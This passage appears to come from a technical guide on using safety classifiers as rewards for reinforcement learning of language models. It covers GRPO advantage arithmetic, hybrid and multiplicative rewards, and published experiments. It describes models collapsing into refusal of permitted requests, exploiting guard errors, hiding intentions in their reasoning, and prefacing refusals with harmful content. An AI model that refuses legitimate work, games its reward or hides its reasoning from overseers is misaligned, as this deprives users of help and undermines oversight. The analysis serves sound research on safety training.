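| 0.982 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.17 |
| 0.980 | 0 | −0.32 | −0.48 |
| 0.975 | 0 | −1.10 | −1.12 |
| 0.970 | 0 | −1.89 | −1.66 |

Suppose the last rollout is instead a real violation that scores 0.05. With the probability as the reward, its advantage is −2.65 and the others get between +0.35 and +0.40, almost the same as if the rewards were seven ones and a zero. GRPO therefore penalizes a harmless answer with a score of 0.970 about 70% as heavily as it penalizes real burglary instructions. Without the division by the standard deviation, the two penalties would be −0.012 and −0.82.

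This ranking of harmless answers could be useful, because if the guard is calibrated, 3% of responses scored 0.97 are harmful, compared with 1% of those scored 0.99. But a team would need roughly 770 labelled responses at each score to confirm that difference. The ranking could just as easily reflect wording, such as a closing line that recommends a locksmith, and training would then add that line to every answer.

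Capping the probability at 0.95 doesn't solve this. If seven rollouts are at the cap and one scores 0.949, that one still gets an advantage of −2.65, because GRPO rescales any gap, however small. Dropping the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, or setting a minimum for the divisor works better. With a minimum of 0.1, the advantage of the lowest rollout in the table shrinks from −1.89 to −0.12.

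REINFORCE++, another algorithm without a second network, avoids the problem by computing the mean and standard deviation over the whole batch. If the batch's standard deviation is 0.3, the gap in advantage between the best and worst rollouts in the table is 0.07 instead of 3.15. Unanimous groups also get nonzero advantages. In a batch where 80% of the 0/1 rewards are 1, every safe rollout gets +0.5 and every unsafe one gets −2, before any KL penalty. But this method compares rollouts from different prompts, so a rollout can score well because its prompt was easy.

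### Whether an ordinary guard can be a reward

*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* says that ordinary guards "cannot serve as inner-loop rewards" because their probabilities are peaked or flat. Policy-gradient methods such as GRPO never differentiate the reward, so the paper's other objection, that the guards' signals are "effectively non-differentiable", is irrelevant. These methods only need a number for each rollout, which is why a rule that marks mathematics answers right or wrong works as a reward.

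Flat scores are less of a problem than the paper suggests. GRPO's advantages don't change when all the rewards in a group are multiplied by a positive constant or shifted by a constant. A guard whose scores run from 0.45 to 0.55 therefore trains the model exactly as if those scores were stretched to run from 0 to 1. Flatness does hurt when random variation in the guard is as large as the real differences, or when the reward multiplies safety by helpfulness, as in the CSRM experiments. With such a reward, raising the safety score from 0.45 to 0.55 increases the product by only 22%, which a modest change in helpfulness can outweigh.

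The Qwen team trained successfully with a 0/1 verdict, which is as peaked as a reward can be, from a guard that applied a single fixed policy. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* measured the results with two judges that did not supply the reward. The share of safe responses from Qwen3-4B without reasoning rose from 64.7% to 100% as judged by WildGuard, and from 47.5% to 99.7% as judged by a much larger Qwen model. Much of that gain came from the model refusing nearly everything, but a second run that also rewarded helpfulness and penalised refusals still reached 98.1% and 86.5%.

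The CSRM paper's results also contradict its claim. The researchers trained Mistral-7B with REINFORCE++ under the policies of several organisations in CoSApien, one policy per run, using either CSRM or Llama Guard 3 for the safety part of the reward. The table gives the safety scores.

| Organisation | Before training | Llama Guard 3 as reward | CSRM as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arab book publisher | 0.560 | 0.622 | 0.766 |
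| Film producer | 0.655 | 0.778 | 0.810 |
| Game developer | 0.525 | 0.709 | 0.797 |
| Public prosecutor | 0.810 | 0.838 | 0.850 |

Llama Guard 3 improved safety in all four cases, with an average gain about three fifths of CSRM's. In a fifth case, a language-learning company, safety appears to fall from 0.810 to 0.709, but all three of Llama Guard 3's figures for that company are identical to those for the game developer, so this is probably a copying error.

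The paper has better evidence that ordinary guards give a *worse* signal. CSRM picked the safer response in 76.3% of Safe-RLHF's pairs, compared with 59.4% for Llama Guard 3 and 59.0% for ShieldGemma, which are not far above the 50% expected from guessing. GRPO depends on this kind of comparison. CSRM was trained on data from Safe-RLHF, so its lead may be smaller on unfamiliar responses. A guard that ranks pairs this poorly can still be useful, because clear violations are easier to tell apart from safe answers than two responses of similar severity are from each other. Random ranking errors also partly cancel over thousands of groups, although systematic errors remain.

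The GRPO run by Lee and colleagues also supports using an ordinary guard, though less strongly. Training Qwen3-0.6B against Llama Guard 3's probability lowered the average of three harmful-response rates and one over-refusal rate from 48.2% to 37.0%. Llama Guard 3 also judged which responses were harmful, so some of the improvement may come from the model learning to exploit the guard's errors. The choice of formula also affects the result. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, converting the same judge's probabilities to 0/1 verdicts made training less effective.

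A safety reward can also come from a general preference model instead of a guard. Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *BEYOND SFT*, used Skywork-Reward-V2, which is trained to predict which responses people prefer. It takes no written policy as input and returns a score rather than a verdict. They compared reinforcement learning on the prompts of STAR-1, a small safety dataset, with ordinary fine-tuning on its example answers. Higher is better in every column.

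| Model | AttaQ (safety) | AIR-Bench (safety) | AIME 2024 (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.37 | 0.26 | 46.3 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.76 | 0.59 | 46.9 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 0.73 | 0.40 | 74.2 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.78 | 0.51 | 74.7 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.81 | 0.58 | 75.2 |

Reinforcement learning did better than fine-tuning in every column, although Qwen3-8B lost about a point on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. AIR-Bench counts refusals as safe, and the experiments didn't test for over-refusal, so part of the safety improvement may come from the models refusing more often. The results also don't show how well a guard would work in place of the preference model.

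### Scoring the answer or the reasoning as well

A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers, and a team has to decide whether the guard should read that text. OpenAI's safe-completion reward models see only the prompt and the final response. The Qwen team had its guard judge both parts:

$$r=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the guard labels both the reasoning and the answer "safe"}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

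In this formula, "controversial" counts as not safe.

The case for reading the reasoning is that it can contain harmful details even when the answer doesn't. Jia and colleagues scored DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions, and found that its full output, including the reasoning, was markedly less safe than its final answers alone. Harmful reasoning matters most when users can read it, as anyone running a downloadable model can. But the scorer was another general preference model, which may have scored the reasoning lower partly because it was rambling and informal.

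One argument against scoring a model's reasoning is that guards can misclassify it. A model that correctly decides not to help with a burglary may first describe the request in detail, and a guard could flag that description. The Qwen team tested guards on manually labelled output from reasoning models, using prompts from BeaverTails. WildGuard's F1 fell from 84.4 on ordinary BeaverTails responses to 71.4 on this output. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, whose training data included reasoning, fell only from 86.6 to 84.0. A guard that does well on answers may therefore need a separate test on reasoning.

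Requiring both the answer and the reasoning to pass also raises the false positive rate. If a guard wrongly flags 3% of harmless answers and 10% of harmless reasoning, and the errors are independent, almost 13% of harmless rollouts get a reward of 0. In a group of eight harmless rollouts, the chance that at least one is wrongly flagged is 66%, compared with 22% when the guard reads only the answers.

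Rewarding harmless-looking reasoning can also teach the model to leave its intentions out of the text, which would make the reasoning less useful for finding out why the model did something. Scoring only the answer reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it, because the resulting advantage also applies to the reasoning tokens.

If users will see the reasoning, the written policy should cover it and the guard should read it. If they won't, the better default is to score only the answer and check the reasoning separately, keeping the result of that check out of the reward.

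### Prompts on which every rollout agrees

After the Qwen team removed the prompts with unanimous verdicts, 13,700 examples remained for training with reasoning and 6,700 for training without it. The team filtered only once, using responses from the untrained model, but the share of unanimous groups grows as the model becomes safer. If each rollout has a 90% chance of a "safe" verdict, 43% of groups of eight are unanimous. At 99%, 92% are unanimous, so only about 5 of the 64 prompts in a batch provide any signal. A team can draw new prompts until the batch is full, but at the 99% rate it would have to generate about 13 times as many rollouts.

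Removing unanimous prompts also has the side effect of favouring prompts on which the guard makes mistakes. If a model always responds harmlessly to 1,000 prompts and the guard has a 3% false-positive rate, about 216 of the prompts will pass the filter because the guard wrongly flagged at least one of their eight rollouts. Every "unsafe" verdict on those prompts is an error. Before training, a team should have a second guard or a person check the prompts on which only one rollout's verdict differs from the rest.

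Prompts on which all eight rollouts are unsafe are the model's worst failures, so it makes sense to set them aside and retry them later, when the model may produce an occasional safe answer.

Keeping only the prompts that the model already handles safely is no better. Lee and colleagues tried this with ordinary fine-tuning, sampling five responses per prompt and keeping the prompt only if the guard passed all five. For Qwen3-8B, the combined harm and over-refusal rate rose from 19.6% before training to 21.3% after.

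### Failed verdicts, latency and cost

A guard that writes its verdict as text will sometimes produce output the code can't read, for example because its reasoning hit the length limit. Scoring the rollout 0 penalises the trained model for the guard's failure. Scoring it 1 is worse, since it rewards responses that cause unreadable verdicts. A score of 0.5 can penalise the model as much as 0 does. If the other seven rollouts in the group score 1, this one gets an advantage of −2.65 with either score.

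The better option is to call the guard again and, if that fails, to exclude the rollout from both the group's average and the update. *RH-Detect* (2026) handles a related problem this way. It used GRPO to train a model that estimates the probability of reward hacking, and gave zero advantage to any output without a readable probability. There, the unreadable text came from the model being trained, which could learn from the problem, whereas here it comes from the guard. A team should still record how often verdicts fail, because a rising rate may mean that the trained model is drifting toward responses the guard can't handle, and rollouts excluded from the update aren't penalized.

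Reading token probabilities avoids parsing but can hide a failure. If the guard assigns a probability of 0.0004 to "safe" and 0.0001 to "unsafe", $p$ is 0.8, although the guard was almost certain to write something else. The code should treat a verdict as failed when the two probabilities add up to less than, say, 0.5.

A guard that returns one token usually adds little time, because it processes a finished response in one pass, while the model being trained generates that response token by token. A guard that reasons first adds a second round of generation. Either kind can start scoring each rollout as soon as that rollout is complete. Memory may be a tighter limit than time when the model being trained is small. For example, Llama Guard 3 has about 13 times as many parameters as the 0.6-billion-parameter model that Lee and colleagues trained against it.

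That GRPO run took 21.3 hours on two H100 processors. The same researchers tested a faster method that uses the guard only as a filter. They told the original model that certain prompts were harmful and should be refused, discarded any responses that the guard flagged, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. This took 3.05 hours, including the time to generate the data, and reduced the combined harm and over-refusal rate to 29.7%, compared with 37.0% for GRPO. The guard rejected fewer than 5% of the responses to harmful prompts, so most of the improvement probably came from the instruction to refuse. The method is a good first choice for a team that mainly wants refusals to plainly harmful requests. It is less suited to a written policy like the hardware shop's, which permits part of an answer and forbids the rest.

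## Why a reward from the guard alone teaches refusal

The hardware shop's policy only lists things its chatbot must not say. "I can't help with that" breaks none of O1 to O3, so the guard is right to label it "safe". A refusal is safe for almost every prompt, so a reward based only on the guard's verdict gives the model no incentive to do anything else.

### The arithmetic of refusing

Suppose a customer asks how burglars get past a front-door lock, and the guard wrongly flags a harmless answer with probability $q$. With a 0/1 reward, the averages are

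$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid\text{answer}]=(1-q)\cdot 1+q\cdot 0=1-q,\qquad \mathbb{E}[r\mid\text{refusal}]\approx 1.$$

Refusing earns $q$ more reward than answering whenever the guard makes any false positives. Neither expression includes the answer's usefulness to the customer.

A refusal gets a value of about 1 partly because of the data guards are trained on. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) audited the training data of two guards. In WildGuard's data, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts were labeled "unharmful". In GuardReasoner's, only 114 of 19,750 refusals were labeled "harmful". A guard trained on such data will rarely flag a refusal, but it will flag some harmless answers.

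GRPO enlarges the difference. In a group with one refusal and seven harmless answers, with $q$ at 3%, the refusal's advantage averages +0.076 and each answer's averages −0.011, a gap almost three times the difference in reward. In 81% of such groups the guard passes every response, so the model learns nothing, but in the rest the update always favours the refusal. Standard GRPO also divides by length, so if a 20-token refusal and a 400-token answer have the same positive advantage, each token of the refusal gets 20 times the weight.

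A probability reward can favour refusing even when every verdict is right. If a refusal that scores 0.999 replaces the answer that scored 0.970 in the earlier group of eight harmless answers about locks, the refusal's advantage is +1.99, the highest in the group. With a 0/1 reward, its advantage would be zero.

One weakness of the derivation is that $1-q$ averages over many possible answers. A guard usually gives the same text the same verdict, so some answers always earn 1, and the model could in principle learn to write only those. But it would have to learn which wording passes on each topic, while a single refusal sentence passes on every topic.

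Two pairs of runs in *Jev-as-a-Reward* come close to testing the derivation directly. In one condition, Jev's probability was the safety reward. In the other, GPT-4o-mini decided the cases on which Jev was uncertain. GPT-4o-mini had flagged more than half of the harmless cases of this kind in the human-labelled sample. Llama-3.1-8B refused 28.7% of OR-Bench's hard prompts before training. After training, it refused 25.6% and 15.7% in the two runs with Jev alone, and 49.7% and 39.3% in the two with GPT-4o-mini added. The derivation predicts this increase in refusals when $q$ rises. Adding GPT-4o-mini had no consistent effect on Qwen2.5-7B, raising refusals in one run and lowering them in the other.

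Because the guard is policy-conditioned, the shop might fix this by adding a rule that forbids refusing questions that O1 to O3 allow. The team would need to run a policy-swap test on that rule first, because a guard trained to pass refusals may ignore it.

### The Qwen3Guard experiment

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* provides the clearest demonstration. The Qwen team trained Qwen3-4B with rewards from its fixed-policy guard, then tested the model both when it answered directly and when it wrote out its reasoning first. All the training prompts were plain or disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a public dataset that also contains harmless lookalikes. The model therefore never saw a permitted request during this training and was never penalized for refusing.

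The team compared the 0/1 reward described earlier with a hybrid reward that also scores helpfulness and penalises refusals. All figures are percentages.

| Version | Safe, by WildGuard | Safe, by Qwen3-235B | Refusals, by WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers, before training | 64.7 | 47.5 | 12.9 |
| Guard-only reward | 100.0 | 99.7 | 96.6 |
| Hybrid reward | 98.1 | 86.5 | 5.3 |
| With reasoning, before training | 59.0 | 43.8 | 6.5 |
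| Guard-only reward | 100.0 | 99.7 | 95.2 |
| Hybrid reward | 97.4 | 83.4 | 6.2 |

The guard-only model gets its near-perfect safety scores by refusing nearly everything in the test. The next table shows that its general abilities barely changed. Arena-Hard v2 measures win rate on open-ended requests, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The other columns cover competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science.

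| Version | Arena-Hard v2 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers, before training | 9.5 | 19.1 | 26.4 | 41.7 |
| Guard-only reward | 8.5 | 19.5 | 25.8 | 42.0 |
| Hybrid reward | 10.7 | 18.2 | 27.7 | 40.8 |
| With reasoning, before training | 13.7 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 55.9 |
| Guard-only reward | 11.7 | 66.3 | 46.7 | 53.1 |
| Hybrid reward | 16.6 | 63.5 | 47.5 | 51.2 |

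The guard-only model learned to refuse prompts that resemble its training data, but evidently not every kind of prompt, since it still solves mathematics problems. A team that checked only mathematics and code after training would not notice the refusals.

The hybrid reward also lowered some scores. In reasoning mode, the model lost 4.7 points on GPQA and 2.1 on AIME, while its win rate on Arena-Hard rose by 2.9. The Qwen team describes general capability as retained, which is fair for direct answers but slightly overstated for reasoning mode.

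### How much of the refusal was wrong

Most of the refusals behind the 96.6% were probably correct. The test set has 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 benign ones. The report gives a single refusal rate and doesn't state which prompts it covers. If it covers all 2,210, the model refused about 2,135. Even if that includes every harmful prompt, the model also refused at least 135 benign ones, or 64% of the benign set. The same calculation for the reasoning mode gives about 50%. If the rate covers only the benign prompts, the model refused nearly all of them.

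*Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by treating the same 2,000 and 210 prompts as two benchmarks, one for safety and one for over-refusal. A team should do the same with its own prompts.

The benign prompts in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) are difficult because they look like jailbreaks, with role-play or hypothetical framing, but the underlying request is harmless. An 8-billion-parameter model refused them 17.5% of the time. Over four attempts at each prompt, it refused 9% of the prompts every time, and these accounted for about half of all its refusals. If refusals were spread evenly across prompts, it would have refused only about 0.1% of them all four times. It is therefore worth recording which prompts a model refuses as well as how many.

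### What the second judge's lower score may mean

Qwen3-235B labels 13.5% of the hybrid model's direct answers unsafe, about seven times WildGuard's 1.9%. The two judges nearly agree about the guard-only model, which almost always refuses, so their disagreement concerns responses that engage with the request.

One explanation is that Qwen3-235B is stricter than WildGuard. It also rated the untrained model 17.2 points lower than WildGuard did, and the gap shrank to 11.6 points after hybrid training. If the trained model had mainly learned to produce harm that WildGuard doesn't detect, the gap would more likely have grown.

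Another explanation is that some of this harm is real, and both WildGuard and the guard used for training miss it. Qwen3-235B isn't fully independent of that guard, because a version of it helped label the guard's training data. That should make the two agree more, so the 13.5% that Qwen3-235B rejects is harder to dismiss.

The reward formula may also have contributed. The guard-only reward gave nothing for "controversial" responses, but the report doesn't state how the hybrid formula, which penalises "unsafe" responses, treats them. If it doesn't penalise them, the model could get a full helpfulness score for borderline answers, many of which a strict judge would reject. Human labels on a few hundred of the disputed responses would show which explanation matters most. Until then, it is safer to describe the hybrid model's safety as between 86% and 98% than to quote the higher figure.

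### The hybrid reward, line by line

The formula uses a helpfulness score $h$ from a preference model:

$$r=\begin{cases}\min(-10,\ h) & \text{if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe}\\ \min(-5,\ h) & \text{if the answer is a refusal}\\ h & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Under the first line, an unsafe response scores at most −10, however helpful it is, and less if $h$ is below −10. The second line caps refusals at −5. Because the unsafe check comes first, a refusal with harmful details in its reasoning is capped at −10. Any other response gets its helpfulness score. The guard supplies the safety and refusal labels, while the preference model's input is only the prompt and the final answer.

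Suppose a group contains six safe answers with $h=2$, one refusal and one unsafe answer. Under the guard-only reward, the refusal gets the same advantage as the six answers, +0.38. Under the hybrid reward, the answers get +0.55, the refusal −1.08 and the unsafe answer −2.24. (These figures use GRPO's formula for the advantage.)

To find the break-even point, suppose again that the guard wrongly flags a harmless answer with probability $q$. The answer earns $(1-q)h-10q$ on average and a refusal earns −5, so answering is better while

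$$q<\frac{h+5}{h+10}.$$

| Helpfulness score of the answer | Answering beats refusing while $q$ is below |
|---|---|
| −3 | 0.29 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.67 |

With $h=2$, the guard could wrongly flag more than half of all harmless answers and the model would still get a higher expected reward by answering than by refusing. Under the guard-only reward, refusing is better if the guard wrongly flags any harmless answers at all.

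The same threshold applies to harmful answers, which is a drawback of the formula. If harmful answers have $h=2$ and the guard catches fewer than 58% of them, the model earns more by giving one than by refusing. The guard-only reward avoids this problem because a refusal already earns the maximum. A category in which the guard misses half of all violations would therefore be more dangerous under the hybrid reward.

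The danger is much smaller if the model can find a safe alternative. A harmless reply with $h=0$ that the guard reliably passes earns 0, and a harmful answer beats that only if the guard catches fewer than 17% of harmful answers. When a customer of the hardware shop asks how to open a neighbour's door, a harmless reply might suggest calling the neighbour or the building's manager.

The formula pushes the model toward such replies because it penalises every refusal. The model card, which FriendliAI reproduces, says the penalty is for "unnecessary refusals", but the formula has no term for whether a refusal was necessary. Since all the training prompts were harmful, every refusal it penalised was of a harmful request. The test results fit this account. If the 5.3% refusal rate covers the whole test set, the hybrid model responded to at least 1,883 of the 2,000 harmful prompts without refusing.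 It didn't necessarily comply with them, because WildGuard judges refusal and harm separately, as *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) points out. Yuan and colleagues explain that OpenAI's safe-completion reward, which multiplies safety by helpfulness, also gives a bare refusal a low score.

Some requests have no useful safe answer, and the written policy may require a plain refusal for them. A team with such rules would have to exempt those prompts from the second line.

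The models that supply the labels and scores both make mistakes. On WildGuardTest, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard found 98.4% of refusals, but 16.7% of the responses it labelled as refusals weren't. An answer mislabelled this way gets a reward of −5 instead of $h$. The helpfulness score comes from a version of WorldPM, a large preference model, fine-tuned on the HelpSteer2 dataset. According to *WorldPM* (2025), starting from WorldPM raised a 7-billion-parameter preference model's score on a helpfulness benchmark from 74.3 to 77.0, so even the improved model can still make many mistakes.

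The penalty also has to apply from the start of training. If a model already refuses in all eight rollouts, each one gets a reward of −5 (unless $h$ is lower), so every advantage is zero and the hybrid reward can't train the model to stop refusing.

### Training runs that did not collapse

Reinforcement learning for safety doesn't always produce a model that refuses everything. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied plain GRPO to four reasoning models. The table shows how often the models gave harmful responses on WildJailbreak and how often they refused XSTest's safe prompts, before and after training.

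| Model | Harmful responses | Refusals of safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 43.0% → 34.5% | 0.8% → 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.4% → 30.1% | 0.4% → 2.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 53.2% → 36.5% | 1.2% → 6.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 49.7% → 12.4% | 0.4% → 25.6% |

Over-refusal grew most in the model whose safety improved most. The two Qwen models hardly began to refuse, but they also remained fairly unsafe. Chen and colleagues attribute the weak improvement to groups in which all eight rollouts are unsafe, because such groups give no learning signal. About half of all groups in their preliminary study were like this.

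This may explain why the same Qwen3-4B went so much further in the Qwen team's run. That team removed the prompts with unanimous verdicts, so at the start the model could learn from every remaining prompt. The tests also differ, and a model could answer XSTest's short questions while refusing harmless requests framed like jailbreaks.

The usual way to prevent over-refusal is to add benign prompts to training. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) mixes harmful and harmless prompts to keep the model from collapsing into refusals. Chen and colleagues reduced Qwen3-8B's refusal rate on XSTest from 14.4% to 1.2% by rewarding usefulness on benign prompts and applying a KL penalty only on those prompts.

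### A refusal written into the prompt

The same failure can appear when the trained model doesn't answer the user directly. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution*, trained a small defence model, based on Llama-3.2-3B, to write one sentence that goes before the user's prompt. A larger model, which is not trained, then answers the combined text. Qwen3Guard classifies that answer, and the defence model receives a reward of 1 for "safe", 0.5 for "controversial" and 0 for "unsafe".

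When the training prompts were all attacks, the defence model learned to write prefixes calling for refusal whatever the prompt was. The paper's example is a school mathematics problem from the GSM8K dataset about children chasing an ice cream truck. Without a prefix, Llama-3.1-70B got the right answer, 25. The defence model's prefix described the problem as an attempt to get past safety filters with a hypothetical scenario and instructed the larger model to refuse, which it did.

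The paper gives only this one example and no failure rate. Reinforcement learning may not be the only cause. The defence model always sees two past attacks alongside the current prompt, and Zhang and colleagues report that small models given this input tend to refuse harmless questions even before training. But the reward could not correct this habit, because refusing a mathematics problem counts as a safe response. After the team added benign problems to the training, the prefixes lowered the larger models' accuracy on reasoning benchmarks by at most 0.6 points.

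### Signs to watch during training

The reward rises as the model collapses into refusal, so it can't be used to detect the collapse. The most direct sign is the refusal rate on benign prompts that the model doesn't train on. Zhang and colleagues kept only the benign problems that Llama-3.1-70B solved in all 16 attempts, and a similar filter makes a good monitoring set. If the model answered a permitted question every time before this training, a later refusal almost certainly comes from the training. With 200 such prompts, a refusal rate of 3% means six refusals, which is a noticeable change and still leaves time to read each one.

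The set should include questions close to the limits of the written policy, because easy prompts can hide over-refusal. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Qwen2.5-7B's refusals on XSTest's safe prompts rose from 8.4% to 10.0% in one run, which is only four more prompts out of 250. In the same run, refusals on OR-Bench's hard prompts rose from 17.9% to 47.8%. A second run with a different random seed reached 76.9%. Both runs rewarded the model for not refusing benign prompts, so monitoring is still necessary when the reward penalizes over-refusal.

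Response length is easy to record, and a sudden drop often means that short refusals are replacing answers. It can also mean that the answers themselves are getting shorter. Llama-3.1-8B's average answer to general instructions shrank from 444 tokens to 183 in one Jev run and 283 in another, yet its refusals on XSTest and OR-Bench did not rise. A judge preferred these less complete answers to the original model's only 23% and 34% of the time. A short answer contains less for a guard to flag, so the reward that favours refusals may also favour less complete answers. Tracking the length of refusals and of other responses separately would show whether refusals are increasing or answers are shrinking.

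*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports less consistent results. Under a guard's reward, the average response grew slightly with GRPO, from 748 to 793 tokens, but shrank by about a quarter with two other training methods. The paper doesn't establish that the shorter responses affected the test results. It suggests a minimum length or an early-stopping rule as a remedy but doesn't test either. A model could easily satisfy a minimum length with a long refusal.

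Repeated openings can reveal a collapse into refusal before the average response length changes much. Refusals tend to begin alike, so a team can compare the first ten words of every rollout in a batch and record the share that use the most common opening. That share should stay low on benign prompts. A rise on harmful prompts is harder to interpret because some of it is intended. The team should also read past the opening, because when *Jev-as-a-Reward* used WildGuard as the reward, some responses began with a refusal and then supplied the harmful content.

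## Combining the safety score with helpfulness

Qwen3Guard's hybrid reward combines safety with helpfulness by capping the score of unsafe responses and refusals. OpenAI multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score instead.

### The safe-completions reward

For GPT-5's safety training, Yuan and colleagues gave each response to a safety-related prompt the reward

$$r=h\cdot s.$$

The safety score $s$ is the severity grade described earlier. It measures how well the response complies with the specification for the prompt's category, such as privacy or illicit behaviour, from 0 (a severe violation) to 1 (full compliance). The helpfulness score $h$ also runs from 0 to 1 and covers both direct and indirect help. Direct help does what the user asked, while indirect help serves the user's underlying goals, for example with a safe alternative or a well-explained refusal. One reward model returns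 a single helpfulness score, which is high if the response does well on either kind of help.

OpenAI also had to change its written policy. The old rules on illicit behaviour were based on the request, so the model refused anything that resembled a request for instructions in wrongdoing. The new rules are based on whether the response would materially lower the barrier to harm. For example, the model can answer a question about car thieves' most effective strategies with a broad overview of well-known methods. It still refuses users who state an intention to cause harm, even if the information would otherwise be acceptable. A team whose policy only sorts requests into allowed and forbidden would have to rewrite it in a similar way, because $s$ is a score for the response.

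Before reinforcement learning, OpenAI fine-tuned the model on examples of three kinds of reply: a full answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal with alternatives. The fine-tuning matters because reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies the model already samples. If the model either complies fully or refuses flatly in every rollout, there are no partial answers to reward.

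### When a partial answer earns the most

Suppose a customer tells the hardware shop's chatbot that they need to feed an absent neighbour's cat, and asks how to open the front door without a key. The chatbot could give the steps, refuse in one sentence, or explain that it can't help with someone else's lock and suggest phoning the neighbour or the building's manager. The table uses invented scores and a group of eight rollouts.

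| Reply | Rollouts | $h$ | $s$ | Reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 2 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.095 | −0.79 |
| Partial answer with alternatives | 3 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.570 | +1.29 |
| Bare refusal | 3 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.100 | −0.77 |

The partial answer earns the most when

$$h_{\text{partial}}\,s_{\text{partial}}>h_{\text{full}}\,s_{\text{full}}\quad\text{and}\quad h_{\text{partial}}\,s_{\text{partial}}>h_{\text{refusal}}\,s_{\text{refusal}}.$$

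With these numbers, it beats the full instructions if their safety score is below 0.60, and it beats the refusal if its own safety score is above 0.17.

The first condition shows a weakness of multiplying, because extra helpfulness can make up for a small violation. If the grader classifies the instructions as a minor violation and gives them 0.7 for safety, their reward is 0.665, which is higher than the partial answer's. To prevent this, a team has to give minor violations a low enough safety score, which in this example means below 0.60.

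The table also shows that the bare refusal and the burglary instructions get almost the same advantage, so training does little to favor refusal until the model starts producing the partial answer. Suppose the safety score is a 0/1 verdict from a guard that misses a share $m$ of such instructions. Their average reward is then $0.95m$, which exceeds the reward for a bare refusal once $m$ is above 11%. Under Qwen3Guard's hybrid reward, the equivalent limit was 42% for a harmful answer with a helpfulness score of 2. The instructions get a higher average reward than the partial answer only if the guard misses more than 60% of them. Giving credit for good alternatives therefore makes training safer and the model more useful.

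A helpfulness scale that starts above zero also helps. If the team rescales the same helpfulness scores to run from 1 to 5, the bare refusal earns 1.4 and the instructions earn 0.48. The guard would now have to miss 29% of the instructions before they earned more than the refusal.

Multiplying helpfulness by the safety score causes a problem when helpfulness is negative, as it can be with many preference models. A poor answer with $h=-3$ gets a reward of −3 if it is fully safe but only −0.3 if its safety score is 0.1, so training would favour the unsafe version. To avoid this, the team can rescale the helpfulness scores to be non-negative or ask a judge to rate helpfulness on a fixed scale. *Jev-as-a-Reward* takes the second approach, using the expected level of a five-level question.

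### Comparing safe completions with refusal training

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models with a setup similar to that of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The models differed only in their safety training, which taught one to either comply or refuse and the other to give safe completions.

Human reviewers then compared the two models' responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, taken from ChatGPT traffic. Three to five people judged each pair without knowing which model wrote which response and without seeing OpenAI's policy. The safe-completion model's safety score was 0.90, against 0.87 for the refusal-trained model. Reviewers found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%, with ties in the rest. The share of responses they rated clearly unsafe was a third lower for the safe-completion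 model.

An automatic grader scored a larger set of about 9,000 prompts. On malicious prompts, the helpfulness of safe responses rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a hard refusal 1 point and a reply with safety advice 2. Safety improved on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent is unclear, but fell slightly on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. The researchers argue that these extra failures are probably less severe. A team with strict prohibitions should test such prompts separately.

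The experiment supports the method as a whole rather than the multiplication alone, because the safe-completion model was also fine-tuned on different examples. To test the effect of the multiplication, a team would have to keep those examples and change only the rule that combines the two scores.

OpenAI also compared two released models, GPT-5 with reasoning and the older o3. GPT-5 scored 0.90 on human-rated safety and had a helpfulness win rate of 0.56, compared with 0.85 and 0.32 for o3. On biology prompts with potential for serious misuse, an automatic grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The models also differ in architecture, training data and general capability, so these figures are weak evidence of how much the reward contributed.

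### CSRM as the safety score

The CSRM experiments also multiplied safety by helpfulness, but their safety score came from a reward model that reads a written policy. They are among the few published experiments in which the same reward model was used to train models under several policies. The Mistral-7B runs described earlier, one for each CoSApien organisation, used policies that were not in CSRM's training data. CoSApien's 40 prompts per organisation were too few, so another language model, Gemma 3, wrote about 2,000 more for each, of which 1,024 were used for training.

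They used two training methods. REINFORCE++ samples eight new responses per prompt as training proceeds. Reward distillation works offline. The original model writes 100 responses to each prompt, and the researchers keep the five with the highest combined reward and the five with the lowest. They pair these at random and minimise

$$\left(\log\frac{R^+H^+}{R^-H^-}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}{\pi(y^-)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right)^2.$$

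$R$ is the safety score and $H$ is the helpfulness score. $\pi$ is the probability under the trained model, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the original model. The plus sign marks the better response and the minus sign marks the worse one. The loss trains the model to shift probability toward the better response by an amount that matches the ratio of the rewards.

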